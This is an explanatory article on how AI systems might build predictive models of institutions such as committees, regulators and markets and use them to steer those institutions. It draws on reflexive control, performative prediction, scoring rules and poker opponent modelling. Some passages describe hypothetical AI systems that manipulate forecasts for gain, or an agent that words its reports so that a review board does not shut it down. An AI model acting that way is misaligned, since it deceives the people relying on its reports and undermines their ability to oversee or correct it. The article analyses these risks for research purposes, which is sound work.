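# Risks of AI systems that build predictive models of human institutions in order to steer them

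## What it means to model an institution in order to steer it

An AI system builds a predictive model of an institution when it learns, from records or direct contact, how that institution responds to what outsiders do. Anyone who has such a model can also start from the response they want and use the model to look for the action most likely to produce it. A company might use one to word a permit application, a trading firm to decide which orders to place, and a general staff to decide what to let an enemy commander see. Some people who study AI risk fear that this ability would let AI systems, or those who direct them, manipulate institutions and gain power. Whether that fear is justified depends largely on the empirical question of how well such models predict the response to a deliberately chosen action.

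An institution is a body or system of people acting under shared rules, such as a firm, a regulator, a court, a market or a military command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* notes that sociologists also apply the word to the family and to human languages. Steering an institution means choosing an input to it because a model predicts that the input will produce a wanted response. The input may be a document, a price, a threat or a leaked memo. It may also be honest, as when an applicant learns that a committee cares about safety and so puts the true safety figures on the first page. Manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons, is only one way of steering.

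### The steering loop

An AI system that uses a model to steer an institution works in a loop. It observes the institution, fits a model of how the institution responds, searches over possible inputs, acts, and updates the model based on what happened.

Institutions leave many observable records. *We Don't Need to Reinvent Our Democracy to Save It from AI*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, lists several for a legislature, including floor speeches, committee votes, contribution records, lobbying disclosures, and drafts and amendments of bills. A committee that issues permits leaves minutes and a file of past decisions. None of these records directly shows what the members believe or have promised one another.

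The steerer then fits a model that predicts the response to a given input in a given situation. The model may be a statistical formula estimated from past votes. It may also be a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, that is given the committee's minutes and prompted to answer as the committee would. Research on world models, the internal simulators that let a robot or a game-playing program try out actions before taking them, provides a formal version of this idea. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) starts from an environment whose true state is hidden. The system sees only part of the environment, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and predicts how each state would change under each action. The team suggests that in a small organization, the hidden state would include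 incentives, beliefs and resource constraints, and the visible part would be communications, transactions and records of performance.

In the search step, the steerer runs candidate inputs through the model and compares the predicted responses. A program can score thousands of candidates this way, while a person can weigh only a handful. But the more candidates a flawed model scores, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of the model's errors.

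Only the fourth step, acting, requires contact with the institution. The steerer then uses the institution's response to update its model. Suppose the steerer thinks a committee is equally likely to worry mainly about money or mainly about its reputation. It expects a committee worried about money to refuse a certain expensive request 80 percent of the time, and one worried about its reputation to refuse 40 percent of the time. If the committee refuses, the probability that it worries mainly about money rises from one half to two thirds (0.5 × 0.8, divided by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). An action can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides, even when it is unlikely to succeed, and a steerer may make a small request first just to see how the institution responds.

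The Shanghai team calls the extension to social systems "substantially more speculative" than the physical case and limits it to systems with clearly defined participants, rules, observation channels, possible interventions and time horizons. It would not extend the idea without qualification to nations or whole populations, where people can respond strategically to the model and predictions can change the behaviour they describe, an effect known as performativity.

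### Forecasting a decision and changing it

A passive forecast is a prediction of what will happen if the forecaster does nothing to change it. An interventional prediction is a prediction of what will happen if someone chooses a particular input. Steering depends on interventional predictions, and a system with a good record in passive forecasting may still make poor interventional predictions.

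*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) illustrates the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it with a firm that can offer some customers a discount to stop them leaving. A passive forecast identifies the customers most likely to leave, but some of those will leave whatever the firm does. The firm needs to find the customers whom the discount would cause to stay. A forecast of a committee's decisions can mislead in a similar way. If experienced applicants favour one style of request, and the committee approves them because of their experience, that style will be associated with approval in the committee's records, but a novice who copies it may gain nothing.

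Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a decision-maker can choose well without a correct causal model. Since the decision-maker only has to pick the better action, data that give a biased estimate of an effect may still support the right choice, and a model of some related quantity may do as well as a causal one. This matters for judging risk because a steerer can get by with a worse model than a scientist would accept.

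### A committee with three possible requests

Suppose an applicant can put the same request to a committee in three ways and has two models to choose from, one that exaggerates badly and another that is much more accurate.

| Wording of the request | True chance of approval | Exaggerating model | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses cost | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Stresses precedent | 35% | 70% | 41% |
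| Stresses safety | 50% | 100% | 40% |

The exaggerating model's predictions are off by 35 points on average, and the closer model's by about 9. But the exaggerating model ranks the wordings correctly, so an applicant who follows it stresses safety and wins approval half the time. Picking a wording at random would succeed 35 percent of the time. The 15-point difference is the steering gain, how much better the outcome is for whoever is steering when they choose the input with the model rather than without it. The closer model ranks precedent slightly ahead, and precedent succeeds 35 percent of the time, so that model's steering gain is zero.

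Fernández-Loría and Provost make the same point with two models of a single customer, where the model with the larger error leads to the right decision. They score decisions by regret, the expected shortfall from the best available choice. Steering gain is instead measured from what the steerer would have done without the model, so it depends on who is steering. A veteran lobbyist who already knew to stress safety gains nothing from the model, while a beginner who always stressed cost gains 30 points.

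Exaggeration harms applicants when they have to compare the request with something outside the table. An applicant who is told that approval is certain may prepare no fallback, pay far too much for the chance to apply, or pass over another committee that would approve 60 percent of the time.

Now suppose the committee notices that every application puts safety first, grows suspicious, and approves only 25 percent of such requests. This is adaptation, a change in how an institution responds once somebody has steered it or it expects to be steered. A random choice would have won approval from an unsuspecting committee 35 percent of the time, so the steerer's gain of 15 percentage points has become a loss of 10. On average, ten requests before the committee catches on bring 1.5 extra approvals and fifteen requests afterwards cancel them, so a steerer who asks only once or stops in time keeps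 the gain.

The example yields four questions to put to any evidence about steering:

1. Is the ranking right? The model has to place the best input first, or near enough.
2. Is the size right? This matters when the steerer must weigh the input against its cost or against other plans.
3. Does the choice improve the outcome, compared with what the steerer would have done without the model?
4. Does the gain survive adaptation?

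A test of predictive accuracy gives evidence about the ranking and the size. To learn whether outcomes improve, somebody has to act on the predictions and compare the result with a suitable baseline. A test can reveal adaptation only if the people affected have a chance to notice and respond.

### Reflexive control

Soviet military researchers had a version of this scheme in the 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre worked at a computing centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defense, where one of the main tasks was to improve decision-making. His colleagues used game theory, and his critics among them insisted that a commander should seek a guaranteed result, whatever the adversary decides. *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, US Naval Postgraduate School, 1986) recounts that in 1963 Lefebvre proposed a system with three parts: one to simulate one's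 own decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. A commander who can simulate the adversary's reasoning can also supply the premises the adversary reasons from. Lefebvre called this reflexive control, and the standard definition is giving an opponent "specially prepared information to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision".

Colonel S. Leonenko, a later Russian officer, explained the mechanism in terms of a "filter", the concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false (summarized in Thomas, 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). The controller looks for the weak link in the filter. Leonenko also ranked opponents by degree of reflex. A side that ignores the other's behaviour has degree zero. A side that models the other but assumes the other is not modelling it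 has degree one. A side that takes into account that its opponent is at degree one has degree two. The applicant in the committee example is at degree one, which is enough until the committee starts to think about applicants.

The theorists expected opponents to adapt. Major General M. D. Ionov warned that the enemy may discover the attempt and take countermeasures, and Chotikul reports the advice never to repeat a technique, so that the opponent cannot work out the method. Chotikul also reports a claim from Soviet experiments that reflexive control can work without any feedback. That would remove the last step of the loop, which is how the steerer finds out that the opponent has caught on. The claim deserves little weight, because Chotikul's study is exploratory and relies on open literature and interviews with two émigrés.

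Thomas describes a case from October 1993, when members of the Russian parliament were occupying their building, the White House in Moscow, in defiance of President Boris Yeltsin. The police let protesters overrun a police communications post. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen", meaning the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and Alexander Rutskoi, the other leader of the occupation, came out on the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard the story from a lieutenant in the interior ministry. Even if every detail is true, nobody knows what the two men would have done without the broadcast, so the steering gain is unknown.

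Most of the evidence for reflexive control is weak because almost any expensive mistake by an opponent will fit the description afterwards. Thomas notes, for example, that some Russians regard the American Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control that lured the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Chotikul anticipates a more basic objection, that nobody can reduce an opponent's thinking to exact quantities. The committee example suggests that steering does not require exact quantities, only a crude model with the right ranking.

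### Who is steering, and toward what

A model of an institution does not determine what its holder will use it for. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good predictors converge on similar answers because their predictions are all scored against the same reality. Steering, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to mean the pursuit of any goal, also depends on which goal is chosen, so two systems with equally good models of a committee may push it in opposite directions.

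Three cases need separate treatment. In the first, a person uses an AI tool to steer an institution. For example, a lobbyist asks an LLM which of three wordings a committee will like best, and then sends one. In the second, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) steers an institution in pursuit of a goal it was given. For example, a firm tells the agent to get a permit, and the agent studies the committee, drafts several wordings and picks one, perhaps without anyone at the firm knowing that it built a model of the committee. In the third, an AI agent steers for a goal nobody gave it, for example by wording its reports so that a review board does not shut it down.

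The same predictive skill would be useful in all three cases, so a finding about how well models predict committees in one case applies to the others, but a finding about motive does not. For example, if a lobbyist can steer a regulator with an LLM, that isn't evidence that an LLM has aims of its own. The cases can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting well takes planning and experiment. If they are right, an agent told only to forecast what a committee will do might start sending the committee test requests.

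### What AI adds to lobbying, marketing and diplomacy

People modelled institutions long before they had computers. Garely points out in *Has China cloned your congressman?*, an opinion piece for The Spectator, that lobbyists hire former staffers to explain what influences their old employers, and that intelligence agencies write psychological profiles of foreign leaders. Advertisers build models too. Chotikul wanted to keep reflexive control separate from advertising, arguing that seeking total control differs in kind from selling a product, but Ionov, who wrote about the theory as a soldier, thought the two were closely linked.

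Schneier similarly expects AI in politics mostly to do what people already do, but with changes in speed, scale, scope and sophistication that can amount to a change in kind (*How AI Will Change Democracy*, Schneier on Security). *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, published on the same blog in January 2023, warned of a hypothetical system that picks out key legislators and finds "the weakest points in the policymaking system". Scale matters because small gains add up. Raising the chance of approval by one percentage point hardly helps an applicant with a single request, but it brings about ten more approvals to someone who makes a thousand.

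Being able to try many inputs quickly helps a steerer most when it can test them on real people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign as its example of what human operators could manage. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues project, conditionally, that swarms of AI agents may run "millions of micro-A/B tests", small trials of one message against another, and spread the more effective messages at machine speed. This projection fits a crowd on social media better than a committee that meets once a month and remembers who wrote to it. To steer such a committee, the system has to test inputs on its model instead, so the results can be no better than the model.

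A committee cannot react to a tactic it has not noticed. Unlike a lobbyist's visit, which may leave a public record, a search through ten thousand drafts on a private computer leaves none. Schroeder and colleagues expect online agents with varied styles and posting times to evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. But the target can use computers too. Leonenko thought computers would make reflexive control harder by letting an opponent check the data and see through the trick, but sometimes easier because a machine lacks the intuition that might make a person suspicious.

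## How far theory says a reacting system can be predicted and steered

The committee in the earlier example changed its behaviour only after it noticed a pattern in the requests, but an economic forecast can change the economy as soon as somebody publishes it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that theory and statistics alone could not produce accurate economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the machine-learning research on this problem, recounts his argument that a forecast with enough authority and reach leads people to act in ways that alter the outcome.

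A forecast can be self-fulfilling, bringing about what it predicts, or self-defeating, preventing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well. In the hospital's records, the first forecast looks correct and the second looks like a false alarm, even if the first led to the death and the second helped prevent a readmission.

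### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, who was interested in election forecasts, each replied to Morgenstern. They argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that will still be right after it.

The argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast share of the vote along the bottom and the actual share up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the result equals the forecast. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the result that each possible forecast would cause. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

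Suppose a party would win 60 percent of the vote after a forecast of a tie, and each point above 50 in the forecast lowers its share by half a point because some voters side with the underdog. A forecast of 60 percent would then lead to a result of 55 percent, while a forecast of about 56.7 percent would be accurate.

This shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to know the curve to find it. If the curve has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. Suppose distancing always prevents an outbreak, and one always occurs without it. Then no probability the forecaster announces is correct, because any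 forecast above one half is followed by few cases and any other forecast by many. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

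There can also be several correct forecasts of the same event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper assumes a relationship between the published forecast and the actual probability of a run under which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be correct. A forecaster who knows this relationship can therefore make a run likely or unlikely by choosing which correct forecast to publish.

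### The Lucas critique

Governments face a similar problem when they change a policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people base their behaviour on the policy they expect. Suppose unexpected inflation has accompanied high employment because firms mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. A central bank that sees this pattern in the data might raise inflation to create jobs. Once firms expect the inflation, they stop making the mistake, and the extra jobs disappear. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, sees the question of whether anyone can predict social events as central to this argument, known as the Lucas critique.

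*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) calculates the size of a similar error for a prediction model. For example, a lender's risk score may affect the interest rate and so the borrower's chance of default. If each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk, switching to a model whose scores differ from the old ones by 20 points shifts actual risk by 10 points. A relation fitted to the old records will miss that shift. With squared error, the added loss is the square of the reaction strength (here, one half) times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

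Old records may not reveal how strong the reaction is. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors show that an analyst needs a record of the predictions, and that even this is not enough in general. If the old model always gave the same score to borrowers with the same characteristics, the analyst may not be able to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the characteristics. Some randomness in the scores solves the problem, and under further assumptions so does sorting borrowers into a few discrete categories. The same problem arises when someone has always sent the same kind of request to the same kind of committee.

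The Lucas critique applies once people have come to expect a policy, so it is most serious for someone who steers openly, repeatedly and by a fixed rule. It does not imply that every statistical relationship fails as soon as somebody uses it to steer.

### Learning a population and steering it

Machine learning ordinarily assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues dropped that assumption and founded the study of performative prediction. They measure a model by its performative risk, its average error on the data that arise once people are reacting to it:

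PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, ℓ is the loss (a penalty for error) on one data point z, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model. θ appears twice because the settings affect both the model's predictions and the data used to score them.

A model is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data that the model itself produces. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it receives gives its owner no reason to change it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that an owner can check whether a model is stable from the model's own data, but can't be sure it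 is optimal without knowing how people would react to every other model.

Suppose the average outcome is 10 plus half the forecast. A forecaster who publishes 10 sees an outcome of 15. If the forecaster refits by publishing each outcome as the next forecast, the following outcomes are 17.5 and 18.75. The gap to 20 halves each time, so the forecasts approach 20, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and his colleagues proved a general version of this when the reaction is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. With a stronger reaction, refitting can fail even though a correct forecast exists. If the outcome is 30 minus twice the forecast, a forecast of 10 is correct, but refitting from 11 gives forecasts of 8, 14 and then 2, each further from 10 than the last.

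Replacing one model with another changes the risk in two ways. The new model may fit the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It may also change people's behaviour so that the data become more favourable to it, which they call steering. This kind of steering works through the prediction itself. A video service can learn which clips a viewer already likes, or it can use its recommendations to move the viewer towards clips that suit the service better.

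### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of how much a firm can influence the people who use its service. Any change to the firm's algorithm may shift each user's data, such as clicks or purchases, from what it would otherwise have been. The firm's performative power is the largest average shift across users that any available change would produce. Measuring the average shift from just one change therefore gives a lower bound on the firm's performative power.

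Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with Google Search and a rival shopping site. In experiments, consistently moving the top result down the page reduced its clicks by as much as 66 percent. Suppose that Google supplies 80 percent of the site's search visitors, that 70 percent of those visitors arrive when the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the average effect across both positions is four fifths of 66 percent. Then Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the site's search traffic. Because some of these inputs are assumptions, this calculation shows how to use the measure but does not establish how much power Google has.

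Under suitable conditions, performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. A firm with none can do no better than fit the data as they are, much as a small trader must accept the market price. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, that personalization increases it and that outside options reduce it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. But the measure averages over a population, so it could miss an adviser who moves only one committee member, even if that member has the deciding vote. It also measures how far people move, but not whether they move in the direction the firm wants.

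The people affected can also steer the firm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a theorem about users who coordinate, for example by adding the same hidden mark to their uploads so that the firm's model learns to link it with a label they want. If 1 percent of users take part and the mark occurs in only one in 10,000 ordinary uploads, the plan works at least 99 percent of the time. The result assumes that the firm fits its data as well as possible, so the firm is vulnerable partly because it learns well.

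### Valid forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can always efficiently find valid forecasts of events that the forecasts themselves influence, even when a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in the outcome. Forecasts are valid here if they match outcomes on average, both overall and within each of many groups and forecast levels that a checker might examine. The proof assumes that outcomes lie within a fixed range, that forecasts change outcomes but not the characteristics used to make the forecasts, and that the forecaster may choose at random between several forecasts. Each quadrupling of the number of observations roughly halves the average mismatch.

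A forecaster can get around the jump by choosing forecasts at random. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 50 percent and a number very slightly above it. Large outbreaks would then follow half the time, as forecast.

Such forecasts may be useless, though. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses between 50 percent and slightly more, with equal probability, will be right on average and will look, from the records, like an honest observer of a fair coin. But the average squared error is about 0.25, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If the forecaster always publishes zero, the event happens 1 percent of the time and the average squared error is 0.01.

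The valid forecasts are therefore stable but about as inaccurate as any forecasts could be in this setting. The forecaster is far more accurate if it pushes the event towards never happening, and equally accurate if it always publishes 100 percent, which makes the event almost certain. If the event is a loan default, a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer almost no defaults to nearly everyone defaulting.

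### A forecaster with a stake in the outcome

Suppose again that the average outcome is 10 plus half the forecast, and that a forecasting program earns twice the outcome minus the squared error. The outcome might be a company's sales, with the program's owner taking a share. If the program forecasts 20, the outcome is 20 and it earns 40. If it forecasts 22, the outcome is 21 and it earns 42 minus 1, or 41, which is the most it can get. The program therefore earns the most by making a forecast that is too high by one, which raises the outcome by one.

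An auditor could easily miss this. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the auditor needs about 100 of them before an average forecast error of 1 reaches two standard errors. Even then, the auditor learns only that the forecasts are too high on average. To find out that the outcome would otherwise have been 20, somebody has to vary the forecast or already know how people react.

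Some people worry about AI systems built only to make predictions, because a system can gain by choosing answers that change the world if its training rewards it for the results of those answers. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this problem for "oracle AI", a proposed system that only answers questions about the world and does not pursue goals on its own.

Whether this happens depends on the training method. Suppose the trainer records an outcome, treats it as fixed, and adjusts the program to earn more on that record. The term equal to twice the outcome is then a constant, so the program can earn more only by reducing its error, and repeated training brings the forecast back to 20. But if the trainer tries different forecasts and keeps whichever earns the most after people have reacted, the program learns to publish 22.

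### What scoring rules can fix

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy rather than for particular outcomes helps, but it does not remove the incentive to steer events. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives honest forecasts the best average score as long as forecasts cannot influence events. When they can, a forecaster can also score well by making events easier to predict.

In the bank example, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy does best by helping to destroy the bank. On the reaction curve that Oesterheld and his co-authors use, an honest forecast of 10 or 90 percent has an expected squared error of 0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty makes one 94.6 percent likely and has an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest available.

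Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect the outcome), there is some reaction curve for which a dishonest forecast scores best, even though the curve has a single correct forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how curves vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The errors need not be large if the reaction is weak. With two possible outcomes and squared error, if each percentage point of change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring forecast will be off by no more than 10 points.

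For two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react. But every such rule has very uneven stakes, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Oesterheld and his co-authors found that training a forecaster against outcomes held fixed leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Which honest forecast it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts below 60 percent and keeps refitting ends at 10 percent, and one who starts above 60 percent ends at 90 percent.

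Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response can also help. In the Covid-19 case, the forecaster can say that an outbreak will follow without distancing and will not follow with it, and both statements are true whatever the government does. But this gives the forecaster a new way to mislead, because nobody observes the result of the option that the government rejects. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent. An honest forecaster sends the decision-maker to the first option and expects a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the first option a 20 percent chance sends the decision-maker to the second, where the honest forecast of 25 percent has a lower expected squared error, about 0.19, and the false forecast is never tested.

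One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. A stake in the outcome therefore becomes a danger when the forecaster gains from something its client does not want. Boeken and his co-authors also propose subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the event was, so that forecasters cannot gain by choosing easy events, but this requires at least two observations of each response that occurs. They also cite work by Rubi Hudson that sets several forecasters against one another in a zero-sum contest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. All these schemes protect somebody who hires a forecaster and controls its reward, but not an institution whose forecaster works for somebody else.

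### How strong the reaction is, and how fast people adapt

How much the program in the sales example can gain depends heavily on how strongly people react. The table varies only the strength of the reaction. The honest forecast stays at 20, and the reward stays at 2 times the outcome minus the squared error.

| Change in outcome per point of forecast | Forecast that earns most | Resulting outcome | Error |
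|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 101 | 9 |

When an institution reacts weakly to a forecast, steering it is barely worth the effort, and when it reacts strongly, the forecast has almost no connection to what would have happened without it. Only measurement can show which row describes a given institution, and the answer is unsettled even for voters' reactions to polls, which have been studied heavily. Polls can draw voters towards the leading party or towards the one that is behind, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are. A trial on a small group may also mislead, because in the worst case the people in the sample make a prediction come true while the wider population makes it false, as Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar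 and colleagues (2026) show in *Performative Learning Theory*.

The basic theory does not cover how quickly people adapt. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, it assumes that people have no memory and react to each model as if it were the first. Researchers have since added memory in various ways, but how quickly a real institution adapts remains an empirical question.

In the sales example, suppose the public eventually notices that forecasts run one point high and starts subtracting a point. The program now does best by forecasting 21. The public reads this as 20, the outcome is 20, and the program earns 40 minus 1, or 39. It no longer raises the outcome above 20, but it still loses 1 for the error. Going back to an honest forecast of 20 would not help at first, because the public would read it as 19 and the program would earn only 38.75. Compared with the 40 it would have earned per round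 by forecasting honestly throughout, the program gains 1 in each round before the public notices and loses 1 in each round afterwards. It gains overall only if the first period lasts longer than the second.

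## Opponent models in games and security contests

Games are the easiest place to measure how much a steerer gains before an opponent adapts and how much it loses afterwards, because the rules stay fixed, every outcome has a score, and a computer can play the same game millions of times. In small games, researchers can calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is the most it could lose to an opponent who knows the strategy and responds perfectly.

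### From counts to a best response

An opponent model is a learned estimate of how another player will act in each situation. The simplest way to build one is to count the opponent's past actions. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes a standard method in which the modeller starts with a few imaginary observations of each action, adds one to an action's count each time the opponent takes it, and treats the resulting proportions as probabilities. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors starts with one imaginary throw of each kind and then sees nine rocks, four papers and four scissors. The counts are 10, 5 and 5, so the model gives rock a probability of one half, and paper and scissors one quarter each.

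The best response is the strategy that does best against the model. Suppose the model predicts rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25 a round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 a round. Since that loss is four times the gain, always playing paper has a positive expected score only if there is a better than 80 percent chance that the opponent is still following the model.

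The safe alternative is to play each throw a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. A player can also compromise by playing paper with probability w and the equilibrium mix otherwise. This earns an average of 0.25w a round if the model is right and risks losing w a round if it is wrong, so the possible loss is still four times the expected gain.

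Counting is harder in poker, because a player who folds does not see which cards the opponent was betting on. It also takes a lot of data. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) typically used 5 million hands to model each of seven programs that played two-player Texas hold'em, and computed an approximate best response to each model. The table gives some of the winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

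| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −129 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 | −148 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 36 | 93 | 41 | 56 |

Each response beat its own target by far more than the near-equilibrium program did, but all seven did worse than that program on average. A60, a weak player, beat every response except the one built for it. Even a small error in the model greatly reduced winnings. The response to one program won 30 percent less against a second program than a response built for the second, though the two programs differed only in how long their makers had run the same algorithm.

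A model of an opponent can be wrong for several reasons. Ganzfried and Sun mention chance patterns in a small sample and opponents who improve over time. An opponent may also play very cautiously at first so that others will model it as cautious, then turn aggressive once they start to exploit that caution.

### What safety costs

Johanson and colleagues proposed a better compromise, the restricted Nash response, which is the player's equilibrium strategy in an imagined game. In that game, the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can against the player's strategy. If p is 0, the restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

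Against the same rock-heavy model in rock-paper-scissors, the method finds a strategy that simple mixing does not produce. For any p between two thirds and eight ninths, the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and never to play scissors. Playing rock gives some protection against an opponent who switches to scissors.

| Strategy | Earns per round if the model is right | Can lose per round |
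|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight 2/3, equilibrium mix otherwise | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Restricted response: paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response earns as much as the simple mixture in the second row at half the risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability as a restricted response does better against the model.

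The amount the player can lose is also limited. The player could always play the equilibrium and lose nothing on average, so p times the gain must be at least 1 − p times the exploitability. The exploitability can therefore be no larger than the gain at p = 0.5, but it can be up to 19 times as large at p = 0.95.

In practice, players often give up much less for safety than this limit suggests. In Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that a player could become far less exploitable by giving up a little of the gain. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports later measurements of the trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. At p = 0.5, the exploitability of an approximate version of the restricted response rarely reached a tenth of the gain, though it could exceed the gain when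 the opponent was already close to optimal.

These trade-offs assume that the model is roughly accurate, which depends on the data. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed hands, putting more trust in the model made the program both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting its actual opponent. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were of no use, but the same number against a crude program that never folded, and called or raised at random, worked well because they forced the opponent into situations it normally avoids. To address this, they set the level of trust separately for each situation, according to how often they had seen the opponent in it. A committee's archive has the same weakness as the self-play data, since it mainly covers the kinds of request that applicants normally send.

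### Adapting during play

Newer poker programs adapt as they play, whereas those described so far learned from a large record before the match. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained a neural network of the type that underlies LLMs. It first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, and then to move towards a best response, going further against weaker opponents. In tests against twelve artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) more per hand than the equilibrium strategy did.

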